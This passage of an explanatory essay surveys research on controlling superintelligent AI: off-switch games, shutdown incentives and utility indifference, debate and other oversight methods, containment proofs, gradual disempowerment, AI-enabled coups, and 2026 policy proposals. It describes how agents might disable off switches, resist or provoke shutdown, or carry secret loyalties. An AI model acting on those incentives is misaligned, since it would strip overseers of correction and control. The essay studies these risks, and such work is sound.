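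A robot can also value information without deferring. The assistant could listen to its owner's answer and then book the hotel anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limit of their game, that the robot learns about the owner's wishes only from the switch. If it could learn about them in another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

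Developers could try to keep the machine uncertain. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is also less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A superintelligence would have a great many, so a company that kept it less sure than its evidence warrants would give up a lot of usefulness.

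### When the machine knows more

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. One of their examples is an assistant that has code for deleting some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

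| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

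Garber and colleagues prove that if an AI's information makes the human's redundant, the AI never needs to defer to the human. They also find cases where giving the human more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less often, so narrowing the gap in knowledge doesn't reliably make an AI more obedient.

A superintelligence would know more than people about most things, but perhaps not about what they want. As long as people know something about their own wishes that it can't work out for itself, it has a reason to ask them. That could be a reason to defer to them about how they want to live, but it would give little reason to defer to them about whether a new reactor is safe.

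### Accepting correction without agreeing

Corrigibility would ideally give people more than this, because a corrigible system would accept correction even when it was sure it was right. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires such a system to tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, and repair broken safety measures or at least report them. The system must also make sure any new systems it builds are correctable.

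They doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make a system let people stop it. Suppose programmers tell a system to learn what gives people the most inner satisfaction, and it starts investigating drugs. It may be quite unsure which drug works best and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The mistake is in the programmers' instructions for learning what is good, and the system isn't uncertain about those.

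Soares and colleagues studied a simpler problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button and the developers add a reward for shutting down after someone presses it. It turns out to be difficult to choose the size of the reward. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 to it if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. By spending 1 unit of that work, it can change the chance to 10% or to 90%. (These numbers are also invented.)

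If the reward for shutting down is 2, the agent expects 6 from leaving its shutdown button alone and 8.3 from making a press less likely, so it tries to prevent a press. If the reward is 20, it expects 15 from leaving the button alone and 18.9 from making a press more likely. An agent that couldn't reach the button itself might then do something alarming to get people to press it. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only while it equals the value of the agent's work.

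Soares and colleagues then examined a method called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. This fixes the simple case but causes two other problems. One is that an agent writing software for heavy machinery won't go to even the slightest trouble to make the machinery obey the button, because the adjustment compensates the agent for any loss after shutdown.

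The agent also has a reason to get its button pressed whenever it has bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent's expected value given no press would be 10, and the adjustment would give it 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected value from 5 to 10.

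Soares and colleagues suggested a direction for fixing the coin problem, and some later researchers think they have found a fix. Soares and colleagues thought the machinery problem was harder, and they concluded that corrigibility was "wide-open". The wiki Arbital calls the larger aim, a system that accepts correction everywhere because it knows it is unfinished, the "hard problem of corrigibility".

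### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) poses the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems suggest that agents satisfying some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

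*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists six assumptions behind the first theorem. Five are familiar from decision theory, such as the assumption that an agent preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with its shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. An agent that meets all six will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to interfere with the button. This is a particular problem for superintelligence, because people would want it to be patient enough for long projects.

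Thornley's remedy is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Having no preference between histories of different lengths is not the same as being indifferent between them. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, even if law paid an extra £100 a year. If she were indifferent, the extra £100 would make her prefer law. An agent with such preferences would try to do as well as it could in both a short run and a long one. It would have no reason to guard the button, because that would take effort away from its work in both.

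Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained simple agents along these lines to collect coins on a small grid. The agents could lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The researchers measured how evenly each agent spread its choices over the possible lengths:

neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

Here p(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The researchers also compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

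Thorstad objects that this method sacrifices too much performance. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one offers 100, a perfectly neutral agent still chooses each half the time, so it averages 50.5 coins instead of 100. This loss matters where an agent could do more good by running longer. It would matter less if people decided how long the agent ran, which is roughly what the method is for. A bigger problem is that nobody knows whether training could produce the same pattern of preferences in an agent that runs a country's power supply rather than one that collects coins on a grid.

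### Whether a request changes anything

Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out the most important fact, that people have asked the system to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because the request is a sign of danger or because it cares about respecting people's wishes. Thorstad accepts that developers can't make an AI do what they want every time, but he thinks such failures are very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He adds that clearer instructions mostly removed resistance to shutdown in tests on current models.

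The argument that a request is a sign of danger gets weaker as the AI gets more capable. A request is evidence of danger only if people might have noticed something the system missed, and a superintelligence could reasonably believe they hadn't. Thorstad's other point, that a system could value respecting a request for its own sake, doesn't depend on people knowing more than the system. Such a system would violate Thornley's assumption about tampering, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. But developers would have to train that value into the system and make it strong enough to outweigh all its other goals, and Thornley argues that training an aversion to tampering would be difficult.

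In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár counted the reward functions consistent with an agent's training and found that, in some new situations, most of them favour avoiding shutdown. They assumed that training settles how the agent behaves in situations it has met, and that all of these reward functions are equally likely. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if she has never seen one. Krakovna and Kramár's result, like the earlier arguments that count goals, depends on ignoring what training tends to teach.

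*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general negative result about agents that simply maximise their total reward. Across a broad class of worlds, including ones where an agent can rewrite its own rewards, no single reward function makes such agents meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button. This does not rule out designs that keep several goals separate, or systems that don't maximise a reward at all.

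### Judging work that people couldn't do themselves

If developers can't be sure that a system will accept correction, they need to tell its good work from its bad. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. There is some hope of this in principle, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, though a plan for reorganising an economy is much harder to check.

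Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Suppose the systems disagree about the total of an account book with about a million lines. The judge can't add up every line, but she can ask each system for the totals of the two halves. Because they disagree about the overall total, they must disagree about at least one half, so she asks about that half next. After twenty rounds they are arguing about a single line, which she can check herself.

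Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this using complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. A judge with limited time who reads one side's argument can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers have short proofs. If she hears two debaters who both play perfectly, she can settle problems in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

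In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% without it, and weaker AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate's advantage over having the judge answer alone depended on the task. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when their only advantage was greater ability. The mixed results are more relevant to superintelligence, because the people judging it may have all the documents and still not understand them.

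A dishonest debater can also present an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent can't find the flaw, even knowing there is one. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate designed to prevent this. Their guarantee assumes, roughly, that tiny changes in how likely the steps are wouldn't change the answer. The theory of debate has improved, but it still applies only to questions that break down into pieces a person can judge. A dispute about how much freedom to give up for safety may never break down that way.

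*Weak-to-strong generalization* means training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements and hoping that it does better than its teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by using small models in place of human supervisors. They measured how much of the gap in performance the strong model recovered:

recovered share = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

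Suppose a weak model scores 60% on a task, and a strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 84% when trained on the weak model's answers. The strong model has then recovered 80% of the gap between 60% and 90%. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, once researchers encouraged it during training to keep its own answers when they differed from the weaker model's. The method recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

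This probably works because the strong model has already learned the relevant idea, and the weak teacher only has to point to it. A child can point at a bird and get an ornithologist to name the species. But a strong model could also learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes. If its teachers were people, it would then tell them what they were likely to believe. Burns and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could tell which had happened. They also warned that their models had learned from writing by people who could already do the tasks, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a superintelligence to learn from.

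People could also supervise a slightly stronger AI, which would supervise a stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies these chains mathematically and with games between models of different abilities. It finds that oversight becomes less likely to succeed as the gap in ability between supervisor and supervised widens.

That gives developers a reason to use small steps, but every extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one supervisor facing the whole gap has a 40% chance of success. Two steps might have a 70% chance each, which gives the whole chain a 49% chance. Four steps at 90% each would give 66%, and eight at 94% each would give 61%, so four steps are best. Engels works out the best number of steps in a similar way. Even the best chain in this example fails about a third of the time. Developers could do better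 by improving each step, or by finding a way to notice a failed step before the next one begins.

The closest practical test so far is probably the 2026 experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained a more capable model, but the researchers already had a score to check its progress against.

### Whether containment is incomputable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that a basic limit on computing makes it impossible to contain a superintelligence. They define containment as a procedure that stops a program whenever it would harm people and lets it run whenever it wouldn't. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021, and people often quote its title as though it settled the question.

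The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program and every input. For any program, we can build a second one that runs the first in isolation and harms someone only if the first finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a program does harm could therefore always tell whether a program finishes. Since no program can do that, no such checker exists.

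The proof is valid, but it applies to a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. Developers don't have to accept every program, so they could use a checker that answers "safe", "harmful" or "can't tell", and run only the programs it calls safe. It would block some harmless programs, so it wouldn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, but it would still protect people. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that, by the same mathematics, no program can determine whether an arbitrary password checker accepts exactly one password. People can still write a particular password checker and prove that it works.

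Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as ones for scheduling trains, but say that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty couldn't be restricted like this. They say it would use a programming language that can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as input. But such a language can also express programs that people can check. Engineers wrote most of seL4, the core of an operating system, in a language of this kind and proved that it does what its specification says.

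Their claim that no checkable program would be useful enough may be right. A superintelligence might have trillions of internal numbers, and nobody can write down a complete definition of harm for a proof to use. These are serious practical obstacles to the kind of verified system that Aguirre allows as an exception, but the halting problem doesn't show that they can't be overcome.

### Which results are proofs

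| Result | Kind | What it depends on or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues on checking programs for harm | Impossibility proof | Covers arbitrary programs, not ones that people design for checking |
| *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* on a single reward | Impossibility proof | Covers agents that only maximise one total reward |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on deferring | Conditional guarantee | The machine wants what people want, and people seldom misjudge its plans |
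| Thornley on interfering with the button | Conditional warning | The agent has a preference about shutdown and doesn't mind tampering |
| Irving and colleagues on debate | Conditional guarantee | Both sides play perfectly, and the judge can check the last step |
| Weak-to-strong generalization and chains of supervisors | Open | Whether they work when nobody has the correct answers |
| Training a superintelligence to be corrigible | Open | Whether the disposition would survive as the system became more capable |

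The two impossibility proofs rule out methods that would work for every program or in every world. Developers need only a method that works for the systems they build, so neither proof shows that control is impossible. The off-switch game doesn't show that control is possible either, since its guarantee is weakest when the machine is confident and its supervisors make mistakes. Anyone estimating the chance that people stay in control still has to judge how likely developers are to solve the two open problems before they build a superintelligence.

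## Whether control survives competition and delegation

Even if developers learn to build superintelligent systems that do exactly what their owners ask, people at large could still lose control. Owners might hand over one decision after another to the systems because anyone who refuses falls behind, or a few owners might keep control for themselves and use it against everyone else.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

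Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many separate decisions to delegate, with no seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could happen even if AI improves in small steps and no system plots against anyone. People influence society openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

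In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of economic output and consumer spending about 70%. Companies grow and roast coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. A superintelligence would leave few such tasks. Most wages would then disappear, and companies would produce whatever the remaining buyers wanted.

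States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry out orders. Governments have paid for schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to shoot. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI police could do without people in these roles. It might go on holding elections, but it would lose less by ignoring the results.

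Ideas and customs have also needed people to spread them. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a culture can become. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody personality called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

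Problems in one of these systems can spread to the others. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can meet their basic needs, but they then depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

All this could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner. Each part of the system could meet its own goal while nobody set a goal for the whole, as with the city's shrinking food reserve.

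Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food and land because AI businesses outbid them. They think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. If AI is obedient, though, that could happen only if the remaining human owners allowed it while they could still prevent it. Relative disempowerment requires much less, and it would already be a loss of control.

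### A firm that keeps human approval

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to companies that don't. An example with invented numbers shows when this would happen.

Two freight companies, Alder and Birch, use equally good AI systems to quote prices to customers. Each company has 1,000 customers a day. The AI prices 990 of the contracts well, earning £100 on each, and misprices the other ten, losing £500 on each. Birch sends every offer immediately and makes £94,000 a day.

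At Alder, managers approve each offer before it goes out. They catch all ten mistakes, but approval takes an hour, and by then a tenth of the good customers have gone elsewhere. The managers also cost £8,000 a day. Alder makes £81,100 a day, less than Birch, so Birch can undercut it, buy more lorries and eventually take most of its business. Approval would pay for itself only if each mistake cost at least £1,790, and mistakes will become rarer as the AI improves.

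The result changes if the law requires both companies to have a person approve each offer. Customers then gain nothing by leaving, so each company keeps its 990 good contracts and makes £91,000. Approval costs each company only £3,000 a day, or about 3% of its profit. Most of the cost to Alder came from being the only company that required approval. But a foreign competitor outside the law could still take customers from both companies, as Birch did from Alder.

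The example includes only mistakes that cost the company money. If the AI's prices put a small town's only grocer out of business, neither company in the example loses anything, and a manager who overrode those prices would make her company less competitive.

### Whether people would resist

Critics doubt that people would let themselves lose control gradually. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the harm worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changes of mind. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives.

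The US midterm elections of November 2026 support him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. The idea that people will gradually lose power without objecting already describes the United States poorly.

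But those voters still had jobs, paid taxes and lived in places where companies wanted to build. Resistance is most likely to work while the economy still depends on people, so the elections are better evidence that people can act now than that they could act later. Superintelligence might also shorten the time between people noticing the problem and losing the means to fix it.

### Owning the machines

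One answer to gradual disempowerment is that people will own the AI, just as shareholders own companies without doing the work. Barnett's claim that people could live well on a tiny share of world income is about comfort, but owning the AI might also give them some control over it.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares humanity's position to that of landowning aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within two centuries they had lost most of their power, even where nobody overthrew them. The new wealth was in factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers. Owners who keep 99% of their share of the economy in each round of growth have about 37% of their original share after a hundred rounds, and those who keep 90% have about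 35% after ten.

This calculation shows that the original owners lose their share, but not that AI systems gain it. The industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also people. If the law doesn't let AI systems own property, and the systems obey it, the wealth these owners lose will go to other people. Millidge's warning applies fully only where AI systems can earn and invest for themselves, and his main recommendation is to prevent that.

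His point about managers is more troubling in the case of obedient AI. Shareholders already know far less about a company than the people who run it, and someone with a pension fund has almost no influence over the hundreds of companies it holds. If a superintelligence ran those companies, their shareholders might not be able to tell whether its plans were good for anyone.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that a few people own most of the capital, while the ability to work is spread widely because people can't accumulate brains as they accumulate capital. Replacing income from work with income from ownership would therefore shift power towards those few unless governments spread ownership more widely.

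*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares policies by how much control they would give people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do people's jobs. A universal basic income gives people money, but they can influence the companies that generate it only by voting in elections. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it still gets its dividends if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, people own shares themselves. In the option that would give people the most control, each person would have a device that could shut down a piece of valuable machinery, so people could still do something like go on strike.

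Trammell and Ho accept that such switches could be very dangerous. A stranger could turn off a hospital's electricity, for example. But the idea shows that people who only receive a basic income have nothing to withhold if a government breaks its promises, whereas workers can stop working.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that even AI systems with interests of their own would leave human property alone, because seizing it could damage the capital markets they all rely on. This would work only if the systems couldn't take human property without making one another fear for their own. Other owners aren't always alarmed by such seizures. When Henry VIII took the English monasteries' land in the 1530s and sold much of it, other landowners were happy to buy.

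### Votes and loyal advisers

People might keep political power after losing economic power. A commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future* says that examples of this seem rare or nonexistent, and mentions Europe's aristocrats. But Britain's hereditary lords kept their veto over most laws until 1911, long after industry had overtaken farming. Formal power can outlast its economic basis by decades, though perhaps not forever.

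Trammell and Ho say this sort of pessimism may be "too fatalistic". For generations, rich countries have paid large sums to the elderly and to disabled people who can't work, which is evidence against the view that states support only those they need. But most workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have reasons to vote for pensions. The owners of an automated economy would have weaker reasons to support everyone else.

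States that live on oil money offer another comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states neglect their people because they don't need their labour, and it wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among places where most citizens live in abject poverty. Most citizens of both countries are fairly comfortable but have little say in how they are governed, which is much closer to relative disempowerment. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. This supports the paper's main recommendation, that governments should tax AI before they stop needing their citizens.

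Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI delegates could argue for people's interests and keep up with faster opponents. For example, a tenant's landlord might want to replace her building with a data centre. A loyal AI adviser could read the planning law, find a missed deadline and write her appeal. It could also contact 50,000 other tenants overnight and help them agree on a common position. This might be its most valuable service, because people often lose out when they can't organise.

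But if the law allows the demolition and the landlord doesn't need tenants, even a brilliant adviser has little to bargain with. The landlord will have an adviser too, probably a more expensive one. And if the tenant can't judge the advice, she has delegated the decision to her adviser and the company that trained it. Advisers would help people most if they still had votes, property or work to bargain with.

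### When a few people keep control

In the opposite failure, a few people keep control and everyone else loses it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed many others to help, or at least not to interfere. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. AI soldiers and officials that simply obeyed would remove the need for human cooperation.

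Secrecy would also become easier. If a plot needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of giving it away, the chance that nobody does is under 2%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 90%. (These numbers are invented.)

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which might pass it on to later systems they help design. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to plan the coup, develop weapons or hack its opponents.

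Making AI more obedient increases the risk that someone will use it to stage a coup. Proposed remedies include rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, audits that look for secret loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most capable systems so they can check one another. A military AI would then have to refuse an illegal order from a president, as a soldier should. But somebody has to decide which orders are illegal, and a commander doesn't fully control a system that can refuse orders. Most people should accept that loss of control, provided that courts, legislatures or voters can correct the system if it refuses the wrong orders.

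The remedies for gradual disempowerment and for coups partly conflict. Competition drives gradual disempowerment, and a single powerful authority could restrain that competition, but giving one authority that much power makes a coup more likely.

### What institutions would have to do

To keep people at large in control, institutions would have to reserve some decisions for them. They couldn't reserve many, because people decide slowly. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that companies will try harder to get around a restriction the more it costs them. The best candidates are decisions that determine who can make later ones, such as starting a war, postponing an election, changing what AI systems may refuse to do, or delegating a new part of government to AI. Reserving a decision means little if people have no alternative to choose, as the city council found when it voted for local food.

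Staying in control would also require deploying AI slowly enough for people to understand its effects. If it takes a year to learn how an AI system changes the way courts work, and a better system replaces it every four months, the courts will have switched systems three times by the time anyone understands the effects of the first. Governments could test each new system in a few courts and wait for the results before allowing the rest to adopt it.

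Rivals would need a way to check that others were keeping to an agreement. Suppose, again using invented figures, that inspectors have a 30% chance each month of finding a secret project. If the project takes twelve months, they have about a 99% chance of finding it before it finishes. If AI speeds up research so that the project takes two months, their chance falls to 51%. Verification is therefore much easier to set up early, while dangerous projects still need a lot of time and large, visible data centres.

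Finally, people would need to remain able to reverse a delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. If a tenth of the officials who can do a job leave each year and nobody trains new ones, fewer than half remain after seven years. Legislatures could make each delegation expire unless they renew it, and pay for enough trained staff to take over the work if they don't. A country that took work back from AI while its rivals did not would be in Alder's position, so reversal might also require agreements with rivals.

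### What the proposals of 2025 and 2026 would secure

Some proposals aim to keep anyone from building superintelligence. They include Aguirre's caps on computation and the conditional prohibition that the October 2025 statement called for.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules, as Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and courts could force companies to dissolve. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted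 in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The bill sets a low threshold. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, it covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Superintelligence, if it means greatly exceeding the best humans at nearly everything, is much further off. A low threshold would stop developers before a system could resist, but it might also cover products that companies already sell.

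A ban would mainly lower the chance that anyone builds superintelligence. It would do less to keep humans in control if someone built it anyway, because the builder would probably be a secret project or a country outside the agreement.

The bill hasn't passed. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump has resisted much milder rules, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. That would require many Republican votes even if every Democrat supported the bill.

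Other proposals would slow development without ruling out superintelligence. Some AI company employees favoured pacing in a July 2026 letter, as did Amodei in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these.

On 30 November, Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that he wrote that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also wanted shared standards,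 so that more cautious companies wouldn't fall behind.

Fourteen days might be enough to find an obvious fault, but not to learn how a system changes a workplace or a government. A company that waits alone also gives up some of its lead, as Alder did. A legal limit would remove that disadvantage at home, but removing it abroad would require agreements that countries could verify.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction and compares it to nuclear deterrence. The threat of sabotage might stop one state from dominating the others, and it doesn't require them to trust one another. But they would have to detect a dangerous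 project in time and agree on what counts as one, and a mistake could start a war. The threat also wouldn't protect citizens whose own government used AI against them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much less ambitious. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document that commits them to internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that it contains no enforceable federal requirements. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which could help owners control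 their models but gives the public no power over the owners.

| Proposal | What it would secure if it worked | What it leaves open | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on computation | Nobody trains or runs the largest systems | More efficient methods that need less computation | A proposal |
| October 2025 statement | No superintelligence without scientific and public agreement | Who judges that agreement, and who enforces the ban | A public call, with no legal force |
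| Sanders and Casar bill | No legal superintelligence in the United States | Secret and foreign projects | Not passed; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| Pacing | More time to test systems and adapt | What people do with the time | Company commitments and calls for law |
| Mutual deterrence | No state gains sole control | Hidden projects, war by mistake, and abuse at home | A theory of how states would act, not an agreement |
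| White House accord | Better checks inside six companies | Enforcement, and everyone outside the companies | In force as a voluntary promise, with first deadlines on 31 December |

The United States and China also agreed in September to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These could help prevent misunderstandings, but neither lets one country check what the other is building.

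None of these measures would keep a person in charge at Alder. Even under a ban on superintelligence, companies could replace most workers and managers with less capable AI, and governments could come to depend on it. If somebody built superintelligence, a country that had already reserved decisions for people, spread ownership and kept trained staff would be more likely to stay in control than one that had only delayed its arrival.

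## Why people disagree, and why the pessimistic default is hard to accept

Estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even among people who have studied it for years. Some of the spread arises because people were asked different questions, many of which cover only extinction or don't assume that anyone builds advanced AI.

### What informed people estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace, whose doubts about the argument for AI takeover appear earlier, has led all four rounds, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. They asked some of these researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or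 similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Other respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster with any AI-related cause, so the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded.

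A separate question, unlike the other two, asked people to assume that advanced AI exists, in the form of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and about 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a worldwide halt, cites this figure and states the assumption behind it. In the 2023 round, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

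AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. On the general question, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He is right that these researchers disagree about the size of the risk, but at least three quarters of them put it at 1% or more.

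With a reply rate of 10%, the people who didn't reply could change the result a great deal. The mean for everyone invited would be about 6% if they would have averaged 5%, and about 24% if they would have averaged 25%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues also point out that AI researchers aren't experts in forecasting.

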